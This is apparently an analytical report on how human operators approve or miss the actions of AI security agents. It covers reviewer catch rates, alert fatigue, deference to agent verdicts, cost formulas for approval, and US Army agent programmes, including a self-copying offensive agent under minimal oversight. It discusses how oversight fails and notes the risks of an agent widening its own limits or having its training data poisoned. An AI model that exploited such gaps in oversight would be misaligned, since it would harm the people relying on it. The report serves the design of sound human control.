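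Over three quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely. But 86 per cent of the testers approved a plainly dangerous command. The two groups were different people, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference between them, but many developers probably overestimate how carefully they check. One interviewee complained that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast agent "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

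Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 per cent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code may not reveal what happened.

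Seventy per cent of the developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved something without close review, against 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The survey gives little support to the idea that briefing people about past incidents will make them review requests more closely, though it can't show that awareness makes anyone careless.

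### Most security alerts need no action

Security analysts have the opposite problem from Claude Code's users, because most security alerts should be ignored, whereas most of the agent's requests should be approved.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied network alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its security operations centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day from 2018 to 2022, and about one in 10,000 was linked to a successful attack. In the later years, at least 27 per cent came from attacks that failed. Another 49 per cent were benign triggers, which are correct detections of activity that had a legitimate explanation, such as the centre's own scan for weaknesses.

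Software could handle 45 per cent of the alerts automatically, which left about 13,000 a day that might need a person. Reviewing those at four minutes each would take 867 hours, or the full shifts of 108 people, and the centre had nine staff. On the day of one successful attack, a single relevant alert arrived among 24,921, and the centre detected the attack. But the network alerts could not reveal four of the eleven successful attacks in the period.

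Other measurements give very different rates of false alarms, partly because they count different things. SC Media reported that Arctic Wolf, which sells security monitoring and so benefits when customers feel overwhelmed, classed 71 per cent of its customers' alerts as false alarms in the year to April 2025. *ADR*, a system that watches AI agents inside a company, filters their sessions and sends analysts only the suspicious ones. The analysts judged 49 per cent of these to be false alarms and 34 per cent to be real problems, according to *ADR* (2026). The other 17 per cent were correctly flagged but harmless, mostly the company's own security testing. Filtering can evidently produce a queue in which careful review often finds a real problem.

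Interviews suggest that analysts don't resent every harmless alert. Yang and colleagues cite two earlier studies, with 18 and 20 security staff. In the first, participants complained about the number of alerts but were surprisingly unconcerned about false positives. The second study's explanation was that most of the supposed false positives were benign triggers. An analyst may therefore think a detector works properly and still expect its next alert to be irrelevant.

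That expectation makes a flood of alerts dangerous. Yang and colleagues note that during the data breach at the American retailer Target, the security software raised alerts and the staff did not act on them. Analysts report that their decisions get worse under a steady stream of false positives, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), though this is their own impression and not a measured decline. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes a more lasting response, in which teams add exclusions that narrow the detection rule. An exclusion hides later alerts of the same kind, including any that a real intruder would have caused.

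### Right answers for unclear reasons

Analysts often judge individual alerts well when they have time. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese gave 12 analysts at a European security operations centre six cases from their own network. The analysts used their normal tools and had 30 minutes, or about five minutes a case. They classified 83 per cent of the cases correctly.

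But the analysts gave both the right answer and a correct explanation only 31 per cent of the time. In one case, 11 of the 12 correctly dismissed an alert caused by developers' ordinary work, but only one could explain what had caused it. Several said information was missing, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the list of the organisation's equipment. One analyst finished in 18 minutes, expressed high confidence and hardly looked at the details.

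Some analysts may have understood more than they wrote down under time pressure. Experienced people can also recognise a pattern without being able to describe it. Still, an analyst who dismisses an alert because it feels normal has little protection against an intruder who imitates normal activity. Analysts misjudged or skipped the exercise's two real attacks in five of 24 attempts, although two attacks are a small sample.

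An analyst's knowledge of what is normal does have value, because much of it is never logged. Yang and colleagues found legitimate scanners that other departments had set up without properly telling the security team. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a working security operations centre, found that the final decision on an alert depended on local knowledge. The researchers therefore had the assistant gather evidence and draft reports, and left the decision to the analysts.

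This evidence includes no controlled study of military cyber operators approving an AI agent's actions. The closest is a simulation that Moosmann and colleagues mention, in which 30 professional analysts from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory sorted alarms. It tested how well they judged alarms, not how much they relied on an agent. Military operators may have stricter procedures and more training than civilian analysts, so their catch rate could be quite different.

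### When the agent has already given a verdict

Moosmann's analysts worked without AI. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested what happens when an agent gives its assessment first. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The 167 participants were professional security analysts from outside Microsoft, and each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious.

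Some analysts saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, while a control group worked without them. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono reversed its verdict on two in each queue, marking one phishing email as harmless and one harmless email as malicious.

| | Saw the agent's verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Missed phishing that the agent called harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Wrongly condemned an email that the agent called malicious | 54% | 48% |
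| Correctly cleared harmless email when the agent was right | 86% | 65% |
| Caught phishing when the agent was right | 88% | 82% |

By wrongly calling phishing emails safe, the agent nearly tripled the share of phishing that analysts missed. Its wrong "malicious" verdicts on legitimate emails had no clear effect. Bono concludes that analysts were not accepting the "malicious" verdicts without checking them, but each analyst saw only one wrongly flagged email, so the trial could easily have missed an increase of 20 percentage points.

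Some of the deference was reasonable. The analysts had been told that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right 95 per cent of the time, and each queue contained 19 correct ones for every wrong one. Seeing the verdicts helped analysts clear about four more of the 19 harmless emails, but they also missed 0.29 more attacks on average. The trial's scoring made catching a phishing email worth four times as much as clearing a harmless one, and by that measure the analysts did better with the agent. They would have done worse with it if catching an attack were worth more than about 14 times as much as clearing a harmless email, which could easily be the case if the attack leads to a stolen administrator password.

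Bono instead concludes that organisations should let the agent close the emails it considers harmless, because analysts mostly agree with it anyway. This would save a lot of time, but nobody would then catch the phishing that the agent had called harmless. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict still caught 54 per cent of it. That is four times the catch rate in Anthropic's trial, which supports the guess that people review better when it is their whole task. However, Bono's analysts also knew the agent's error rate and earned more for accuracy, which may explain some of the difference.

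### How the same analyst can trust too much and too little

In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) watched people sort a sequence of alerts in a simulated security operations centre. An AI tool recommended a severity rating for each alert, and some recommendations were misleading.

Two patterns were most common. Some participants accepted more and more of the tool's advice, decided faster and began to call the answers "obvious". Others became sceptical after an early mistake and kept checking and overruling the tool even when it later did well. Participants were also more likely to accept advice worded assertively than advice worded cautiously, and a run of high-confidence recommendations moved them towards automatic acceptance faster.

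These results fit the earlier experiments on complacency and algorithm aversion, but they are weak evidence by themselves. Not all the participants were professional analysts, and Malamas and Koutras don't report the number of participants or any effect sizes. They also state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order. If so, the sceptics saw no more early errors than the others did, but may have noticed them more or minded them more.

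The same person can both overtrust and distrust automated systems. Some participants in the simulation switched between accepting and checking, depending on how critical or unclear an alert seemed. An analyst in a real centre may also learn to dismiss a detector's alerts because they are nearly always harmless, and to approve an agent's requests because they are nearly always right. None of these studies followed one person through both tasks, but each habit is a natural response to a queue in which one answer is usually correct.

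Such an analyst could ignore a detector's alert about a real intruder, then approve the agent's request to isolate a server that is only migrating. The analyst's answer to a survey question about trust in automation would average the two habits and might not reveal a problem. Training that made the analyst more sceptical of everything could improve decisions about the agent's requests but worsen decisions about alerts. To find the problem, a team would have to keep separate counts of missed attacks among the alerts its analysts dismiss and wrong actions among the requests they approve.

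## Deciding which actions wait for approval

If operators catch few errors in a long queue, a shorter one should help, but a team has to choose which actions stay in it. There is no time to decide on each request as it arrives, so the team has to decide in advance for each kind of action. Each kind should be defined by its target as well as its command, because isolating a laptop and isolating the only DNS server take the same command but have very different results.

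### Four questions about each kind of action

The most important question is whether the team can undo the action. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes rules for AI in software security and ranks reversibility above his other criteria because it "converts an error into a cost". An action isn't necessarily reversible just because an opposite command exists. A team can reconnect a server in a minute, but it can't recover the orders customers placed elsewhere in the meantime, and the reconnection may depend on a service the agent has just cut off. Ghanem would let an agent isolate a working server without approval only if automatic restoration exists and somebody has tested it.

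The team should then ask how many people and services depend on the target. The number of machines named in the command is a poor guide to this, because blocking one internet address may cut off a whole branch office that shares it.

The third question is whether delay would do harm before a request could get through the queue and review. If it would, Ghanem argues, approving each action is not an option. The organisation can either let the agent act within limits set in advance or not automate the action.

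Finally, waiting for approval makes more sense when a person knows something the system does not, or can find it out. An operator who knows about tonight's migration, or can phone the person who runs the server, may change the outcome. If the operator sees only the log that the agent has already read, their review adds little beyond a second reading.

These are plausible answers for four kinds of action:

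| Action | Can the team undo it? | Reach | Delay does harm within | A person may know | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address for an hour | Yes, it expires by itself | Usually small | Seconds | Little | Act-and-report |
| Install a tested patch on an office file server | Yes, by automatic rollback | One office | Days | Whether staff have a deadline tonight | Veto window |
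| Isolate a customer-facing server | Yes, but the outage does harm at once | All customers | Minutes | Whether a migration is under way | Approve-first |
| Delete an administrator's account | No | Every service that uses it | Hours, if the agent suspends it first | Which services use it | Approve-first |

A veto window suits the patch because somebody may have a good reason to object, but the patch should still go in if nobody answers. It is a bad choice for an action that would be disastrous if it went ahead while the operator was away from the screen.

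The hardest actions to decide on are both urgent and impossible to undo. Often the team can split them, as in the last row, where the agent suspends the account immediately and only the deletion waits for approval. If no smaller step would hold off the attacker, somebody senior has to decide beforehand which harm the organisation would rather risk.

Ghanem adds a fifth criterion, whether an adversary can shape the information behind the action. This matters for any action an intruder might want to trigger, such as isolating the DNS server. He would also reserve some decisions for people, however urgent they seem, including switching off a security control, retraining a detection model and changing the agent's own limits. Human approval seems essential for changing the limits, since they don't restrict an agent that can widen them itself.

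### Levels of automation

Many schemes of this kind derive from a 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. The paper divides an automated task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the ransomware mix-up, the agent collects the server's logs, concludes that the renaming looks like ransomware, chooses to isolate the server and sends the command. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

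They measured the degree of automation on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person. The three arrangements in the table correspond to levels 5, 6 and 7. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person. Level 8 does not qualify as act-and-report because the computer informs the person only if asked.

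The stages let an organisation automate most of a task and still keep the last step for a person. Ghanem describes a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which AI systems worked without human help. They found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted patches for 68 per cent of those. This is a good reason to let software look for flaws and draft patches alone, but a much weaker reason to let it install them untested, because about a third of the flaws it found did not get an accepted patch.

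Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, offer a current scheme for security teams, with five levels modelled on the car industry's levels of driving automation:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts read raw logs and block addresses by hand |
| 1 | Software scores alerts and recommends actions, and analysts decide |
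| 2 | Software isolates ordinary machines but waits for consent before isolating critical servers |
| 3 | Software removes phishing emails and isolates machines, and consults analysts about uncertain or novel cases |
| 4 | Software contains ransomware, starts the recovery and updates its own detection models, and analysts audit it periodically |

Level 2 is probably the most useful model for an approval step because it separates actions by target. Level 4 conflicts with Ghanem's rule about retraining. His rule seems safer because an intruder who can influence a model's training data may be able to teach it to ignore an attack.

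Mohsin and colleagues also give a formula for how much autonomy a task should have, with every quantity between 0 and 1:

autonomy = 1 − (*a* × complexity + *b* × risk) × (1 − trust)

Here *a* and *b* are weights. Suppose both are 0.5 and a task scores 0.9 for complexity and for risk. Raising trust from 0.5 to 0.9 then raises autonomy from 0.55 (level 2) to 0.91 (level 4). The task is as dangerous as before, but the software now does it with hardly any supervision. At full trust, the formula gives full autonomy for any task.

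This is more worrying because Mohsin and colleagues define trust as the analyst's confidence rather than measured reliability. In their model, that confidence rises with good explanations as well as with good performance. Even an agent that deserves its operators' trust will sometimes be wrong, and the formula has no term for whether anyone can undo the result. The formula is therefore better as a description of how autonomy tends to grow than as a rule for granting it.

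### When approval is worth its cost

A team can check its choices with some arithmetic. Compared with letting an action run immediately, approval pays when

p × h × L > (1 − p) × f × M + D

The left side is the expected loss that approval prevents. A request is wrong with probability *p*, the operator catches a wrong request with probability *h*, and each catch averts a loss *L*. The right side is the expected loss that approval causes. A request is correct with probability 1 − *p*, the operator wrongly refuses a correct one with probability *f*, and each such refusal causes a loss *M*, for example because an intruder stays on the network. Every request also adds *D*, the loss from the delay and the operator's time.

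With invented figures for two kinds of isolation:

| | Employee's laptop | Main customer server |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the action is wrong, *p* | 1% | 5% |
| Catch rate, *h* | 50% | 50% |
| Loss averted, *L* | $200 | $500,000 |
| False-rejection rate, *f* | 3% | 3% |
| Cost of blocking a correct action, *M* | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Delay and review, *D* | $100 | $1,000 |
| **Approval saves, per request** | **$1** | **$12,500** |
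| **Approval costs, per request** | **$694** | **$3,850** |

For the laptop, approval would cost $100 and save only $2, even if the operator caught every error and never refused a good request. For the server, approval saves money if the operator catches more than 15.4 per cent of errors (3,850 ÷ 25,000). Anthropic's testers caught 14 per cent, and at that rate approval would cost slightly more than it saved.

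An action that passes this test can still be unsafe. At a 50 per cent catch rate, each server request still carries an expected loss of $12,500 from errors that the operator approves. If that is too much, the organisation needs a smaller action or a more reliable agent. Legal duties may also require a person's consent for actions that don't need it under this test.

The catch rate in the formula has to be the rate for the agent's own errors, and these may be harder to spot than errors a tester invents. Ghanem explains why with a result from research on software reliability. He applies it to AI systems that write and check code, but it holds equally for an agent and its operator:

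errors that get through = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the cases that mislead the agent also tend to mislead the operator, for instance because both rely on the same incomplete log. Ghanem suggests measuring this overlap by dividing the operator's miss rate on the agent's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted ones. An operator who misses 30 per cent of planted errors but 60 per cent of the agent's has a ratio of 2, and catches only 40 per cent of the agent's errors instead of the 70 per cent that the planted errors suggest.

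### Sorting the invented shift

In the invented shift, twelve of the 1,200 proposed actions are wrong. Suppose the team sends its operators only the 120 gravest, and that these include six of the twelve wrong ones. The catch rates below are assumptions, except that the first is close to the testers' rate:

| Sent for approval | Wrong actions among them | Catch rate | Wrong actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
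| All 1,200 | 12 | 14% | 1.7 |
| The 120 gravest | 6 | 70% | 4.2 |
| The 120 gravest | 6 | 30% | 1.8 |

If operators catch 70 per cent of the errors in the short queue, they stop more than twice as many errors as in the long queue, with a tenth of the requests. If they catch 30 per cent, they stop about as many errors as in the long queue, but all of them are grave. Requiring approval for every action, with operators catching 14 per cent of errors, would stop only 0.8 of the six grave errors on average. Operators would also block fewer correct actions in the short queue. If they refuse 3 per cent of correct actions, they would block about three, compared with 36 in the long queue.

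A catch rate of 70 per cent may be optimistic. The analysts in Bono's phishing trial caught 54 per cent of the attacks that the agent had called harmless, and at that rate operators would stop 3.2 of the six grave errors. The example also assumes that the gravest tenth of the requests contains half the errors. If errors were spread evenly, those 120 requests would include only 1.2 wrong actions, and operators would stop 0.8 of them at 70 per cent. They would then stop fewer errors in total than if every action needed their approval, but still more of the grave ones. A team can find out where its agent's errors fall by reviewing past actions of each kind.

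Adding a few more kinds of action to the short queue may not stop any more errors, because the extra requests can tire the operators. Suppose the queue contains six errors and operators catch 70 per cent of them, or 4.2 on average. If 30 extra requests, one of them wrong, lower the catch rate to 60 per cent, operators still stop only 4.2 errors, now out of seven. Some of the errors that now get through may be worse than the one that was added.

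With only 120 requests in the shift, or 15 an hour, a request waits about one minute 20 seconds on average before its four-minute review, which is quick enough for most isolations. An action due within a minute still can't wait for approval, so it has to run under act-and-report or not at all.

Six of the 1,080 actions that don't wait are also wrong. Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions, checking a sample afterwards catches more errors than requiring approval for every one. He offers this as a hypothesis for others to test, and the invented shift suggests that it may not hold for a random sample. Two operators working without a pause could carefully review 240 of the 1,200 actions. If those were chosen at random and the operators caught 70 per cent of the errors in them, they would find 1.7 of the twelve errors. They would catch the same number by approving every action at a 14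 per cent catch rate, and would do so before the actions ran. Sampling should do better if the team picks the actions most likely to be wrong, or uses each error it finds to prevent others like it.

### Small actions that add up

Sorting actions by type can miss cumulative harm. Isolating one laptop for ten minutes is trivial and easy to reverse, but isolating 400 in the same ten minutes closes the office. Backup equipment creates a similar problem. A network with two DNS servers can run on either one, so isolating a DNS server seems minor. If the agent then isolates the other, the network has no working DNS server.

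The remedy is to limit the total number of machines isolated. The agent might need approval to keep more than ten laptops isolated at a time, or to isolate the last working machine of any kind. All the agents on the network have to share one count, or five agents with a limit of ten each could isolate fifty laptops between them.

Such a limit will also stop the agent during a real outbreak, when it has good reason to isolate many machines. The operator should receive a single request to raise the limit, with a list of the affected machines, instead of a separate request for each one. An intruder who learns the limit might use it up with false alarms before starting the real attack, so reaching the limit should trigger an alert.

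### Wrong labels

The sorting also depends on knowing what each machine does. An inventory may list a server as a spare when it actually runs the payroll. An agent that relies on the inventory will then classify the server as safe to isolate and the isolation as too minor to need approval. The worst errors may therefore be the ones most likely to bypass the operator. If three of the six grave errors in the invented shift were wrongly labelled as not needing approval, operators with a 70 per cent catch rate would stop 2.1 of the six instead of 4.2.

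An agent should not grade the severity of its own actions, because whatever misled it about an action can also distort the grade. Simple software can assign the grade from the command and the target, and require approval for any action aimed at a machine missing from the inventory. But this software will repeat the inventory's mistakes, so somebody also has to check a sample of the actions graded as minor against what the target machines do.

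### How US Army Cyber Command releases tasks

US Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's defensive and offensive network operations, is making these decisions now. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about a dozen people who build AI agents for particular jobs, such as network analyst. The agents train in an isolated test environment and later work on the Army's part of the military network while people check and retrain them, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026).

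Staff at US Army Cyber Command watch an agent do a routine task, and a governance board inside the command then decides whether the agent may continue unsupervised, according to Ceder (2026) in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. In August the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that the command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk" (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*). In October he told the Army's annual conference that all work still had a human in the loop.

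The meaning of "in the loop" is unclear here. Ceder describes people watching the agents, and agent teams that check in with a human team daily. In both arrangements, agents act without prior approval unless particular actions also wait for consent. A board that releases tasks from approval should record whether each task was previously watched, checked daily, or approved action by action, because removing all supervision is a much smaller change for a task that had a daily check-in than for one that needed consent for every action.

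There is considerable pressure to release tasks from human approval. Eubank said in April that if AI only augments people, "we're going to be more behind than we believe", according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). He has also said that an agent can finish work in two days that took an analytics officer six months.

Project Griffin, a separate Army pilot, would automate the response to attacks. In its call for proposals, reprinted in IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, the Army asks for a system that automatically isolates machines or blocks traffic once suspicious behaviour meets set thresholds, and that records every action. In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for the work, worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*).

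The specification addresses several of the four questions. According to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, the system will take seven kinds of action, from temporary firewall blocks to patching. Administrators must be able to undo its commands, stop pending actions at the higher tiers within seconds, and adjust the "confidence thresholds" that govern its responses.

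A single threshold for every action would be a mistake. Rearranging the inequality shows how likely an action must be to be wrong before approval pays:

p > (f × M + D) ÷ (h × L + f × M)

With the invented figures, approval is worthwhile for the customer server whenever the chance of error exceeds 1.6 per cent, so the agent should act alone only if it is at least 98.4 per cent sure. For the laptop, approval isn't worthwhile however unsure the agent is. The rule works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that the agent is right about 98 times in 100 when it reports 98 per cent confidence.

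### An offensive agent with "minimal human oversight"

The command's plans for attack go further. For *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) obtained documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme for agents that move through an adversary's networks by themselves and "neutralize" targets. In *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, Stanciuc (2026) found that public records support part of this account. The centre that runs the programme with the command states that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", and it picked one company's bid on 8 October. The centre planned a prototype for about 23 November, according to its slides. In one example on the slides, the agent starts on one laptop and then makes a copy of itself for a tablet and two nearby computers.

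For ECHOTRIBBLE, the answers to most of the four questions are worrying. Neutralising a target can include deleting something from it, which may be impossible to undo. Software that copies itself can reach machines nobody meant to attack. People may also know things the agent can't learn from inside the network, such as whether a hospital uses the same server.

An operator may not be able to approve each action. The tool is supposed to work on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, so the operator might have no way to receive a request or send a stop command. The operator would then have to decide before launch which machines the agent may touch, what it may do to them and when it must shut itself down. This requires foreseeing what the agent will encounter, which is much harder than judging one proposed action with the evidence on screen.

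David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a halt to AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous". The command may have secret safeguards. It did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026).

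### What evidence should justify a release?

Eubank said in October that none of the command's agents "have strayed to this point", and that the command would "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". Reducing them gradually is sensible, and Mohsin and colleagues also recommend it, but a clean record can be weak evidence of reliability. An agent that makes a mistake once in 100 actions on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 actions without one.

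A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* actions without an error, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. In the invented example, approval is no longer worthwhile once fewer than 1.6 per cent of server isolations are wrong. To show that the agent meets that threshold, a team would need about 190 consecutive isolations without an error, which would take nearly eight years at two a month. For rare and serious actions, the evidence has to come mostly from exercises on a copy of the network, including some in which a tester tries to trick the agent into acting.

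To check that the record is clean, the board also needs people with enough time to review a sample of approved actions carefully. If operators catch 14 per cent of wrong actions and the board counts only those, it will put the error rate in the hypothetical shift at 0.14 per cent, when it is really 1 per cent.

Tight limits may also account for much of a good record. Eubank credits the command's "tight framework" for the agents' behaviour, and if he is right, their record does not show what they would do without it. The Army made the mistake of carrying its trust in Patriot's automatic mode into different conditions. It was pleased with the mode after using it against Scuds in 1991, and by 2003 it had made it the default in skies full of friendly aircraft. A release should therefore cover only the kinds of action and the conditions the team has tested.

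Eubank compares the agents to human operators, who also start with narrow permissions and earn wider ones. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a supplier can replace the model inside an agent overnight, and every copy of an agent shares the same weaknesses, so all the copies could misread a log in the same way, which human analysts would not. Ghanem recommends measuring again after every change of model or supplier. He would also record the name of whoever approved each widening of the limits, and give that decision to someone independent of the team that builds the agents.

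When the board releases an action from approval, it should also decide what would reverse that release. For server isolations, the board might return the action to approve-first after one wrong isolation or a change of model, until the team has repeated its tests. If the board waits until after an accident to decide this, it will be under pressure from people who have come to depend on the agent's speed.

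## Preparing the approval request and the operator

Sorting the actions cuts the invented shift's queue from 1,200 requests to 120, which gives the operators time to review each one. How many errors they catch depends largely on what each request shows them and how well prepared they are to judge it.

### Two requests to isolate the same server

Suppose the agent sees thousands of files changing names on the server that takes customers' orders, and proposes to isolate it. A poor request might read:

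> Ransomware detected on ORDERS-2 (confidence: high). Isolating this server now will stop the attack and protect customer data. Approve?

The request gives a conclusion without the evidence, so the operator can't check it. The request also doesn't mention that isolation would stop all online sales. Its assertive wording may make approval more likely, as assertive wording did in Malamas and Koutras's simulation.

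A good request for the same isolation might look like this:

| Item | What the operator sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Disconnect ORDERS-2 from everything except the security team's management link. Leave accounts and sessions alone. | The exact command |
| Reach | Online sales stop for all customers. The warehouse system also reads from this server. | Equipment list and last week's traffic |
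| Evidence | The orders service renamed 4,212 files between 02:10 and 02:14. It made no connections to unfamiliar addresses. (Link to the log lines) | Server logs |
| What would show it is wrong | A planned migration, or renamed files that still open normally. The maintenance calendar has been offline since 01:40. (Links to five of the files, and the phone number of the server's owner) | A fixed checklist for this kind of alert |
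| Best alternative | Block ORDERS-2 from other internal machines but leave customers connected. Any encryption on the server itself would continue. | The agent |
| Deadline | 02:30. If nobody answers, the agent applies the alternative. | The team's rules |
| How to undo it | Reconnect through the management link, which takes about a minute. Lost sales are not recoverable. | The team's last test |
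| Past errors | 3 of 60 such proposals were wrong, two of them during planned maintenance. | The team's reviews of exercises and real cases |

An operator can probably settle this case within four minutes by opening one of the files or phoning the server's owner. The request also shows that the calendar is offline, so the operator knows not to treat a missing migration notice as a sign of an attack.

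The entry most worth adding to the approval request states what would show the action to be wrong. Lumbroso argues that an agent should say what would have changed each consequential choice, because otherwise nobody can distinguish a reasoned choice from one the agent would have made regardless. He expects that an agent may fill this entry with plausible text, so he proposes testing it. For example, if the agent says that a planned migration would have changed its decision to propose isolation, a tester could give it the same case with a migration notice in the calendar. If it still proposes isolation, the stated condition probably doesn't describe how it decides. Lumbroso hasn't shown that his proposal improves approvals.

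### Does it help to see the agent's reasons?

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people directed unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent that recommended a plan and a backup. The recommended plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. One version of the display showed only the plans, another added the agent's reasons, and the fullest also listed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

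*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 131 students. The aid was wrong in a quarter of missions. A basic display showed how much weight the aid gave to each of a vehicle's capabilities, and a fuller one also showed the aid's calculations and the outcomes it predicted.

The results for Mercado's experiment come from Bhaskara (2017), who reviewed this research for Australia's defence science agency in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*:

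| | Basic display | With reasons | With reasons and uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado: accepted correct advice | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Mercado: rejected wrong advice | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Tatasciore: accepted correct advice | 86% | 91% | not tested |
| Tatasciore: rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% | not tested |

Giving reasons helped people accept good advice in both experiments, but it clearly helped them reject bad advice only in Mercado's. The kind of error may explain the difference. Mercado's participants had received messages about the mission, so they could see from the agent's listed reasons that it had overlooked something they knew. Tatasciore's aid missed or miscalculated the effect of conditions such as rain, and students had 25 seconds to notice this by comparing a graph with a map. A security operator who knows about tonight's migration is like Mercado's participants,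 while one who must find a mistake deep in a log is like Tatasciore's students.

The agent's reliability also matters. For *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues ran an experiment with 193 people, varying how reliable an automated aid was and how much of its reasoning it showed. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, showing more reasoning helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable aid but didn't prevent over-reliance on the more reliable one. People may not examine the reasons closely when the advice is nearly always right. This is discouraging for approval requests, because a good defence agent will be right far more often than any of these aids.

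If the students' results carried over to the invented shift's short queue, which has 114 correct requests and six wrong ones, adding reasons would lead operators to make about six fewer false rejections but catch only 0.06 more errors. Preventing false rejections is worthwhile because each one could leave an intruder on the network. But if a team adds reasons and sees fewer disputes, that doesn't mean its operators are catching more mistakes.

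Other reviews are fairly positive about giving reasons. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* finds that people tend to perform better when automation gives reasons for its proposals, and that well-designed displays shouldn't add to their mental workload. But more detail isn't always better. In a convoy-routing experiment that Bhaskara describes, people accepted fewer wrong routes when they saw the agent's reason, such as fog in the area. Adding the age of the fog report removed the benefit, apparently because people weren't sure how to interpret it. Since even information that seems clearly relevant can have this effect, a team needs to test its request form on operators before relying on it.

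### Confidence scores and persuasive explanations

Tatasciore and colleagues also tested confidence labels. For half the students, the aid labelled each recommendation as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The students learned that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent confidence, and the aid was right that often.

Even these accurate labels had no measurable overall benefit. Students used them mainly to decide how readily to agree. When the label was "highly confident", they accepted 91 per cent of correct advice but rejected only 64 per cent of wrong advice. When it was "somewhat confident", the figures were 87 and 74 per cent. An operator can use a label to decide which requests to check more closely, but not to find the mistake in them.

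In an earlier study of aircraft icing, pilots deferred less to an aid when they could see its current confidence, but many disagreed with every low-confidence recommendation, including the correct ones.

A language model's stated confidence is probably less useful than these labels, because it may not be accurate. Dykstra, a security researcher at the defence contractor RTX BBN Technologies, argues in *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) that current AI systems write almost as fluently when they lack good grounds for a claim as when they have them, and that their stated confidence is only weakly related to their reliability.

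The team's own count of past errors is a better figure to show, as in the last row of the good request. In Wang, Jamieson and Hollands's combat experiment, people relied on an aid more appropriately when they knew how reliable it was. The count should cover the kind of action being requested and include the number of cases, so operators can see how uncertain it is. If errors cluster under some condition, such as planned maintenance, the request should include that too.

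Explanations can raise trust without helping people catch errors. Students in Tatasciore's study rated their trust in the aid slightly higher when they saw its reasons (2.60 out of 5 instead of 2.41), but they rejected almost the same share of its wrong advice with or without them. Their overall accuracy rose by about four percentage points, so the added trust was not simply misplaced, but almost all of that gain came from agreeing with correct advice more often.

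The form of an explanation seems to matter. Lumbroso cites work by Chen and colleagues in which showing people how much each factor had influenced an AI's answer persuaded them without improving their judgement, while showing them comparable examples did improve it. A request to isolate the orders server could therefore include two short extracts from earlier logs, one from a real ransomware attack and one from a migration, so that the operator can see which the current activity resembles.

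### Asking for the operator's view first

Researchers have also tried to make people think before they see or accept a recommendation, using designs called cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

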